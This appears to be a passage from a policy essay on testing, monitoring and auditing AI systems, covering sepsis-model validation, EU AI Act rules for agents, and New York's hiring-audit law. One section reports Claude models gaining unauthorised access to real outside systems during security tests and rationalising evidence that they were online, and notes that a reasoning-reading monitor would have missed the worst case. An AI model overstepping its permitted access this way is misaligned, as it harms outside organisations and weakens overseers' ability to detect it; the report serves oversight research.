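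In its reply, the Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. These accounts conflict on numbers, but even an exact count would not show who has time to attend every meeting or whose wording stays in the text. About 200 people registered for the November 2025 plenary, including representatives of consumers, trade unions and small firms, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A large plenary has limited influence over a paragraph that a handful of experts draft between meetings. The Commission is right that the work needs industry's technical knowledge, but a provider's engineer who knows what a second server costs may never have seen a rural ward at night.

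The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions, which the Commission is free to decline. The announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), followed two days later.

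The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. It remains unsettled whether this extends to drafts, agendas and minutes. The Commission argues that it doesn't, because these documents have no legal effect. In an earlier letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process.

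Those documents matter more for thresholds than for most technical details. A finished standard might include a four-hour limit with no reason given. The minutes could show whether the committee had looked at hospitals with few nurses or had simply chosen a time that every provider present could already meet. If the committee had looked at such hospitals, the rural hospital could use its reasoning to judge whether the limit suits its own wards.

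### Evidence that could settle the argument

The two sides disagree partly about how much the harm from the same failure varies between places. Hospitals could measure this if they recorded each outage in the same way, including its length, the time until the warning, the share of patients nurses checked and the cases they missed. If the harm per hour were similar everywhere, a general limit would be justified. If it varied fivefold with staffing, as in the invented example, a limit for the whole sector would have to take staffing into account.

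No single hospital could collect enough data. The city hospital misses about 0.06 cases per hour in normal operation and 0.09 during an outage. It would need records from about 480 hours of outages to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With one 90-minute crash a month, collecting them would take almost 27 years, but 27 similar hospitals could do it in one year. Existing incident reports can't replace these records because they cover serious harm and leave out the outages that harmed nobody, which are needed to calculate a rate.

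A health regulator would be better placed than a general AI committee to pool these records and revise the limits. Other sectors would need their own limits, since a bank can often repeat a delayed loan decision but a hospital can't undo a delay in giving a patient antibiotics. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly favours stricter controls where the possible harm is more severe.

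The records could show that a 90-minute limit leads to 0.2 more missed cases per crash than a 15-minute one, but not whether avoiding those cases justifies buying a second server for every hospital. Whoever decides that should publish the ceiling on harm along with the time limit, so that a hospital with fewer nurses or more patients can work out whether the time limit is strict enough for its own wards.

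## Does evidence gathered before release hold in use?

A provider can show before release that its sepsis software catches 80% of cases and recovers from a crash within 90 minutes. Supporters of certification and testing regard such results as a good guide to later behavior because a model file doesn't wear out. Software that passes a test in January should give the same answers to the same inputs in December. Supporters of monitoring reply that the inputs and the people who act on the outputs will change, so test results quickly go out of date.

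Researchers can check both views against deployed models that outsiders have measured. One of the most fully documented is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

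In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published results for a sepsis prediction model on 27,697 of the university's patients and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of the 38,455 hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

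University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. The model is unlikely to have gone out of date, because the patients were in hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, soon after the release. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic's figure was of little use to a hospital, which wants a warning before its doctors suspect sepsis.

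A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults shows how much timing matters. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2024) gives a figure of 87% when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.62 for the same study. A score that rises after a doctor has ordered tests can improve the reported results without helping the patient.

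Patel and colleagues pooled outside studies of several Epic tools, so their results also show whether the sepsis model was typical.

| Epic tool | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC in outside studies | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
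| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's evidence held up well for the deterioration tool and badly for three of the others. Some of the gaps reflect which patients were studied. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients, and the lowest readmission result came from 467 people receiving antibiotics at home. Even the deterioration tool, which matched Epic's figure on average, did much worse in one group of COVID patients, so an accurate average is only weak evidence of how well a tool will work at any one hospital.

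### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting when each system switched to it. For each system, they chose the alert threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

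| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the developer's figure was reasonably accurate. The old version, which ran unseen on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But a hospital could not have used Epic's AUROC to set its threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of these cases.

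The last column is relevant to resilience. Scores from the first hour are unreliable for patients without a full blood count, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore them. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. No alert could have come long before these patients developed sepsis, but a hospital with a slow laboratory should expect worse performance than the headline figures.

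The definition of sepsis still affects the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUROC fell to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Most visits in the full sample ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and these patients are easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. A hospital that wants the alert for its wards should ask for results on admitted patients.

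Measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate each patient or each prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston, which ran the model without local training. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Assessing the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

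Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing. They suggest that early false alerts silenced later, useful ones. Their Tufts result comes from one untrained copy of the model, so it doesn't rule out muting elsewhere. But a hospital should test its own muting rule before relying on it, because the provider's evidence can't cover a setting that the hospital chooses.

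### How much of the gap is drift?

Most of the discrepancies in the Epic record existed from the start. They came from a poorly chosen outcome, a different group of patients or a local threshold, so monitoring for drift would not have found them. Dutta and colleagues looked for a decline week by week and detected none in nearly six months, although the training data were already about ten months old when the study began. But clinicians never saw the scores, so the study couldn't detect changes caused by people reacting to them.

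Results for other models are mixed. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* followed a model that predicts deaths after surgery and found a statistically significant but modest fall in AUROC. The new patients differed from those in the original data, so time may not have been the cause. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites growing evidence that drift degrades clinical models' performance, but only a few recent reports of monitoring systems in operation. Testers can therefore say that a good result can last for months, but they can't predict how long it will last, because a single change of laboratory equipment can suddenly end it.

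Alerts also affect the outcome labels that monitoring relies on. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines this problem for deployed models in general. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only after a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture, so an alert that prompted those orders could help make its own prediction count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch, so a large effect is unlikely in that study.

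A silent trial, like the one at Mass General Brigham, avoids this problem. The model scores real patients on the live data feed, but nobody sees the scores until the hospital has compared them with the outcomes. Both sides have reason to support such a trial, because it gathers evidence in the place where the model will work, before clinical use. But the trial can't show whether nurses will respond to the alerts.

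### Does good procedure predict good performance?

People who rely on certificates must also assume that organisations with better procedures have systems that work better. None of the Epic studies records whether a vendor or hospital held a certificate, or how mature its procedures were, and the Carnegie Mellon trials didn't measure performance. These studies therefore provide no evidence on whether certification or process maturity improves outcomes.

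The closest thing to a comparison is for one procedure, local training. All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had retrained the model, and Tufts had not. Tufts falls in the middle of the others' range when judged by each patient's highest score, but does much worse when judged score by score, at 0.62 against 0.75 to 0.86. Local training may explain that difference, but the two teams also used different time windows and ways of combining the scores. A fair test would run the retrained and original models on the same patients.

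A fair test of certificates would need more hospitals. In one of the studies that Patel and colleagues pooled, the AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Suppose the average AUROC were 0.03 higher at certified hospitals. With that much variation, researchers would need about 83 certified hospitals and 83 uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a 5% risk of a false positive. They would also have to account for hospitals' budgets, because a hospital that can afford a certificate can probably afford more data specialists. Following the same hospitals before and after certification would help them do this.

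Epic's first model suggests that procedure could matter when a provider defines success. A provider can fully document a definition based on billing codes, test against it and keep every result, and an auditor who checks only that the file is complete will find nothing wrong. If practising doctors must approve the definition, they have a chance to object. Auditors should therefore check who had to agree to the main choices as well as whether the records exist.

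### Agents without a fixed task

A sepsis model has one task, but a general-purpose model can draft contracts, answer patients' questions and write software, and an agent built on it can act on the results. The model's provider can't test every task before release because customers invent new ones afterwards.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran a small office vending machine. It found suppliers and managed stock but sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. A later version with better oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where customers were actively looking for weaknesses, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. As with the sepsis model, a good result at one site was a poor predictor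 of the result at another.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act is poorly suited to AI agents. The Act works best when a system has clear boundaries at release, its risks stay fairly stable, and duties divide neatly between provider and deployer. But an agent's risks can change whenever someone gives it a new tool or permission.

An agent's legal category depends on its intended purpose, which is hard to determine for software that can do many things. Under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer isn't enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Even when the provider excludes these uses, a customer may still use the agent for them.

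For agents that do count as high-risk, Article 15's requirements on accuracy, consistency and robustness are an uneven fit:

- **Accuracy** needs a right answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance need, efficiency and local policy, so two different decisions may both be defensible.
- **Consistency** usually means that accuracy or robustness varies little over time, so it inherits the weaknesses of those measures.
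- **Robustness** suits agents best because it doesn't depend on a single right answer. But a backup system, one of the Act's examples, won't stop an agent from pursuing its goal by unacceptable means.

The criticism of accuracy is slightly overstated, because many agents have tasks with checkable results, such as booking the right appointment. Even the housing agent's work can be partly checked, since assigning one flat to two families would break a plain rule. Providers can test the checkable parts before release and have people review samples of the rest.

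Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, which suits agents better. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that deployers have few duties relating to performance, mainly logging and monitoring, even though they choose an agent's tools and permissions. For example, a hospital that lets an agent order blood tests has changed what the agent can do to patients, even if the provider's test file stays the same.

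### Continuous checks on agents

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes replacing occasional audit reports with a continuous stream of small tests. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where "posture" means an up-to-date picture of whether an organisation's protections are working. An agent may exist for only a few seconds, so an annual audit would never examine it.

Suppose the hospital uses an agent to chase missing blood results. It can read records, message the laboratory and reorder tests. Under TAIP, the hospital would take these steps:

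1. It states a claim, such as "the agent never reorders a test without a nurse's approval", and identifies the risk, the records that provide evidence and the limit, here zero unapproved orders.
2. Software collects the orders and approvals, counts the orders that lack approval and compares the count with the limit.
3. The software checks the result against the success criteria from the first step and records a pass or fail, with a trail back to the evidence.
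4. It repeats the check on a schedule or after an event, such as a change in the agent's permissions.

The hospital can then combine the results for one agent or for all its agents, and can share the combined results with a regulator. Because the policy is separate from the checking method, a change in the law would require new claims but not a new way of running the checks.

This would detect a broken rule far sooner than a yearly visit, but only if somebody had written that rule. If the hospital later lets the agent message patients, every check on blood tests could still pass while the agent gives patients dangerous advice. Each new permission should therefore prompt a review of the claims as well as a rerun of the old tests.

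More checks produce more false alarms, as in drift monitoring. If a hospital checked 20 claims for each of 100 agents every hour, and one check in 1,000 wrongly reported a failure, it would get 48 false failures a day. If a single failure marked the whole hospital as failing, the hospital would pass in only about 14% of hours even when nothing was wrong. Lupo and colleagues compare the combined result to a supermarket bill, which turns many items into one total. Prices can be added because they share a unit, but an unapproved blood test and a late log entry have no common unit, so the hospital should keep serious failures separate.

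Lupo and colleagues also graded 13 existing frameworks from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit, and found none ready for continuous assurance. They gave NIST's framework 0 for audit because it has no method for turning measurements into an audit decision. TAIP reached level 4, but its designers wrote the scale. The grades are based on features such as automatic evidence collection, and don't show whether systems under any of the frameworks fail less often. Lupo and colleagues illustrate TAIP by applying an Australian government guardrail to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The example shows how to break a claim into checks, but doesn't show that the checks prevent harm.

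### Hiring software built on another company's model

A provider that builds on someone else's model may lack the information to run such checks. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* contains guiding questions, developed by academics with a bank's software and compliance teams, on Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and the contents of the technical documentation. The questions apply to hiring software that uses an outside company's language model to read CVs and job descriptions, score applicants and help produce a shortlist, while recruiters make the final decision.

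The hiring software's provider is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but the model's developer has much of the information needed to do so. Asking the questions before release can expose that gap while the provider can still request more documents or choose another model. Older software that compares weighted keywords is easier to audit, although it may not match "led a team" with "managed staff", which means much the same. A provider that can't get answers about a language model could reasonably choose the older software despite this weakness.

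Test results gathered before release can stop being accurate if the model changes later. For example, if a developer replaces the model behind a provider's hiring software without changing how customers connect to it, the software may rank the same people differently even though the provider has changed nothing. The provider could guard against this by running 200 invented CVs with known scores through the software every night and suspending the shortlist if the scores move beyond a set limit. Its contract with the developer should also require notice of any change to the model.

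The 2026 amendments to the Act help when a company adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. That company becomes the system's provider, and the original provider must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, so a developer could avoid these duties by adding that restriction to its terms.

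The questions help a provider find missing evidence, but nobody has yet shown empirically that providers who answer them build fairer or more reliable hiring software.

### Duties over the test environment

A test result also depends on where the test took place. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during security tests. The same partner company had built all the tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

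Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July. The company had searched about 141,000 test records but missed a set that also involved internet access. It found the fourth case in August while gathering records for METR, which is now conducting an independent investigation. That incident had gone unnoticed since January. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found no others as serious.

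Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also contributed by explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet and pursuing their tasks recklessly. A separate case supports that conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Better isolation would reduce the harm from such behaviour but would not correct the behaviour itself.

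The incidents exposed weaknesses in both testing and monitoring. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal the risk of misbehaviour this severe because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, and says that building tests that represent real use remains an open research problem. Its newer live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. But a different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. Monitors should therefore check a system's actions against independent records rather than rely only on the system's own explanation.

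The hospital could make a milder version of the same mistake. If engineers disconnect the laboratory feed in a test copy that is still linked to the ward screens, nurses will receive a false warning and start checking patients by hand. This could happen even if the model is faultless and the test is well designed, so somebody must be accountable for the test environment as well as the model.

For a high-risk test, whoever builds the environment should show that it is isolated. The model's supplier should confirm this independently, since it knows better what the model can do. Before each run, a named person should try to reach an outside system from within the environment and record the result. The instructions should state which systems the model may access, and someone on duty should be able to stop the run. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased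 models without cyber safeguards.

The AI Act does little to assign these duties because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, it mainly regulates models and systems, while an agent's risks also depend on its surroundings. An auditor can still ask for the dated connection check, the permissions in force during the run, and the name of whoever approved them. If the provider can produce only a design document that specifies "no internet access", the auditor should treat the test conditions as unverified.

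## Do audits change what organisations do?

When an auditor treats a provider's test conditions as unverified, that finding protects nobody until someone acts on it. Supporters of audits expect action to follow because regulators can fine the organisation, customers can leave, and a critical report can embarrass managers into fixing the problems. Sceptics reply that most audits lead to nothing beyond a report. If nothing happens after a bad result, the audit mainly reassures people who never read it, and it may make them less careful.

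The main test so far is New York City's Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software for hiring and promotion. The law doesn't cover resilience, but researchers, auditors and a state watchdog have examined how it works.

### What the hiring law requires

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a ban on using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the ban, explains that the auditor must at least calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group with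 the highest share. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 54 of 200 women (27%), the ratio for women is 0.9. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

The employer must publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. It must also state the number of applicants whose group was unknown and the date it began using the tool. The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool.

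Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has still complied with the local law, which lets it keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but a different agency enforces them.

### Who decides that the law applies

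The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors. A company that gave a tool's score half the weight and two interviews a quarter each would therefore need an audit, while a company that weighted all three equally could use the same software without one.

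Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders can't see how. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, the figures were 14 and 12. The researchers also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

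These figures don't measure compliance, because an employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning nobody outside the company can tell whether it is breaking the law. The students would also have missed notices that employers send only by email, and the sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. Even so, a public audit requirement has failed in an important respect if 155 trained searchers can't tell which employers it covers.

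Wright and colleagues propose basing the law's scope on the system's purpose. Any software that scores or ranks applicants would then need an audit, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give the results.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had one.

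In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that about 96% of published ratios were above that level, because an audit contains many ratios. If an audit reports 18, and each has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio is 52%. Some low ratios will also occur by chance. A group of 50 applicants with a true selection rate of 50% has a 6% chance of being selected at a rate below 40%, which would give a ratio under 0.8 against a group at exactly 50%. A single low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but the law doesn't require anyone to do so.

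High ratios aren't dependable either, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the example above, suppose 50 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 54/250, or 21.6%, and their ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.72. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed how much data was missing could be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants are distributed like the known ones, the figure is 28%, which is still high.

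The median is a poor cutoff for auditing employers that interview only the best-scoring applicants. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Members of that group score above the overall median 0.85 times as often as members of the other group, which looks acceptable, but they reach the top 5% only about 0.66 times as often.

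Some audits barely tested the tool. Auditors may use "test data" when too few real records exist, and the city sets no requirements for such data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Several employers' reports contained identical results for the same vendor's software, probably because the law lets employers pool their records. Pooled results don't show how the tool treats applicants at any one company.

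The reports can't show whether tools became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 from 2023. Employers and auditors sometimes overwrote the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, a better ratio could mean that the vendor fixed the software or only that different people applied.

### The auditors' own account

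BABL AI, the company where Lam and colleagues work, produced about 16% of these reports. Although they earn money from the law, they are frank about its weaknesses. A tool doesn't have to pass its audit, and an employer doesn't have to reduce any bias the audit finds. Little stops auditors from making their audits easy to win clients, or clients from looking for the most lenient auditor, a practice accountants call opinion shopping. An auditor that adopts stricter rules on independence than the law requires takes a business risk. Lam and colleagues warn of "audit-washing", in which an audit distracts from, or even excuses, the harm it was supposed to prevent.

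Other evidence supports this account. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared whether tools "passed", sometimes without knowing most applicants' demographic group, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market breach the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer may have stopped using the tool in the city, but it did not answer their questions.

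An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad audit result, because publishing it gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year-long violation. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost much more, although one they cite, against iTutorGroup, settled for $365,000. The likelihood of paying matters more than the maximum. For example, an employer that sees a 1% chance of the full year's fine and a 5% chance of a $365,000 settlement can expect to lose about $5,500 by hiding the report and $18,000 by publishing it.

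### Enforcement up to late 2026

The chance of a fine may have been lower than the estimated 1%. When Gerchick and colleagues published in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. In December that year, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the findings, which cover the law's first two years. The city agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency found one problem in the 32 published bias audits it reviewed, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

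The second comparison is more damaging because the 32 audits were already public, so the agency needed no new powers to read them properly. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. By contrast, better call routing would help only applicants who suspect that a tool rejected them, and few have any way to know.

The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints correctly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decisions are among the agency's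 priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The agency's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still states the ban on unaudited tools and invites complaints. All this makes enforcement more likely, but it is not yet evidence that employers behave differently.

### Why findings lead nowhere, and four remedies

Birhane and colleagues argue that AI audits rarely achieve the promised accountability. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, one reason they give is that auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and so fail to understand the organisation around it. The New York audits fit this description closely, because a report can show that a tool selects one group at 70% of another group's rate without revealing who bought the tool, who chose the cut-off or who could change either.

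With a framework that also covers processes, like the one Kim and colleagues built, an auditor would know whom to ask for a correction, but nobody would have to make it. Supporters of audits have proposed several remedies, and the evidence from New York is relevant to each.

New York chose mandatory publication as its remedy, which has worked badly on its own. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would post them all in one place and keep the old versions. This would stop employers from quietly replacing a report. Because it would not reveal employers that never commissioned an audit, it depends on the broader scope that Wright and colleagues propose.

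Powers to inspect would let a regulator check an employer's claim that the law doesn't cover its tool. Auditors need better access too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer often can't help, because the vendor holds the software and training data, and the city's rules impose duties only on employers. But the 32 misread audits show that inspection powers are of little use to an agency that lacks the skill to interpret what it finds.

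**Named follow-up duties** address the sceptics' objection most directly. The hospital failed the earlier criterion audit, but the procedure ended there. A law could give a named member of the hospital's board 30 days to fix each problem the audit found or publish a reason for not doing so, and require the auditor to check each fix. The board member could still give a weak reason, but patients and regulators would know who gave it. New York's law has no such step.

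The threat of a lawsuit gives an employer a reason to fix a biased tool, but also a reason not to publish the audit that reveals the bias. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body protects employers that publish. Complete immunity would be unfair to applicants whom a tool has already rejected. A better rule would make hiding a bad result more expensive than admitting it, for example by raising the fine for a missing report and reducing penalties for an employer that publishes a problem and corrects it promptly.

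### Cases in which change followed

Some employers changed their practices without being penalised. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some to avoid the tools altogether. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. These companies were reacting to the audit requirement rather than to an audit's findings. Applicants may not have benefited, because the recruiters who replace a tool may be more biased than the tool, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit recruiters.

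Face-analysis software is a clearer case of correction. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru published a test of commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and named the three companies whose products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the next year, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The contrast suggests that publicity worked, although companies that know the test can improve their results on it more than their performance elsewhere.

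Other examples are less certain. Epic released a new sepsis model the year after University of Michigan researchers published poor results for the old one, but Epic may have already planned the change. Anthropic discovered a fourth security incident while gathering records for METR, so an outside review can reveal a problem before the reviewer has written anything.

Public bodies respond to audits too, though slowly. In 2023 New York's comptroller also made recommendations on how the city governs its own use of AI. A follow-up by the comptroller's office found that the city had only partially carried them out by April 2026, according to City & State (2026). The city had defined its terms, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and started a process for assessing risks. But some of those assessments were voluntary, and city agencies still reported their own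 tools. This progress can be measured because the comptroller's office followed up, which Local Law 144 doesn't require bias auditors to do.

The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits. Wright and colleagues cite a two-year experiment by Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

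This result shows that audits can change behaviour, but under conditions that New York lacks. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could punish a factory for exceeding it, so a truthful report had consequences. In New York, even an honest auditor would be measuring a ratio for which the audit law sets no minimum.

### What carries over to resilience

Most weaknesses of the hiring law could reappear in a law on resilience audits.

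| Under the hiring law | In an audit of the sepsis system |
|---|---|
| Employers decide whether their tool is covered | The hospital calls its alert "advisory" and skips the audit |
| No ratio is too low | The auditor reports a six-hour recovery, and the hospital has complied |
| Auditors can pool several employers' records | The provider tests with another hospital's results and misses the faulty unit conversion |
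| Auditors can invent test data | Engineers simulate only faults that the software already handles |
| New reports replace old ones | Nobody can tell whether recovery has become faster |

Missing data should be a smaller problem for resilience audits than for bias audits. A bias auditor has to wait for enough people to apply and state their race, while a resilience auditor can disconnect the laboratory feed the same day. Complaints should also work better for some resilience faults, because nurses notice when scores stop appearing. But nurses are no more likely than job applicants to notice scores that are wrong but look plausible.

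Organisations may also have less incentive to hide recovery times than impact ratios. Lawyers can compare an impact ratio with the four-fifths rule, but they have no similar threshold for recovery time, so a hospital that publishes a recovery time of 160 minutes takes less of a legal risk, at least until a patient dies during an outage. Setting a limit would make the audit more useful but would also give hospitals a stronger reason to conceal failures, so a regulator should require hospitals to publish their results before it introduces the limit or at the same time.

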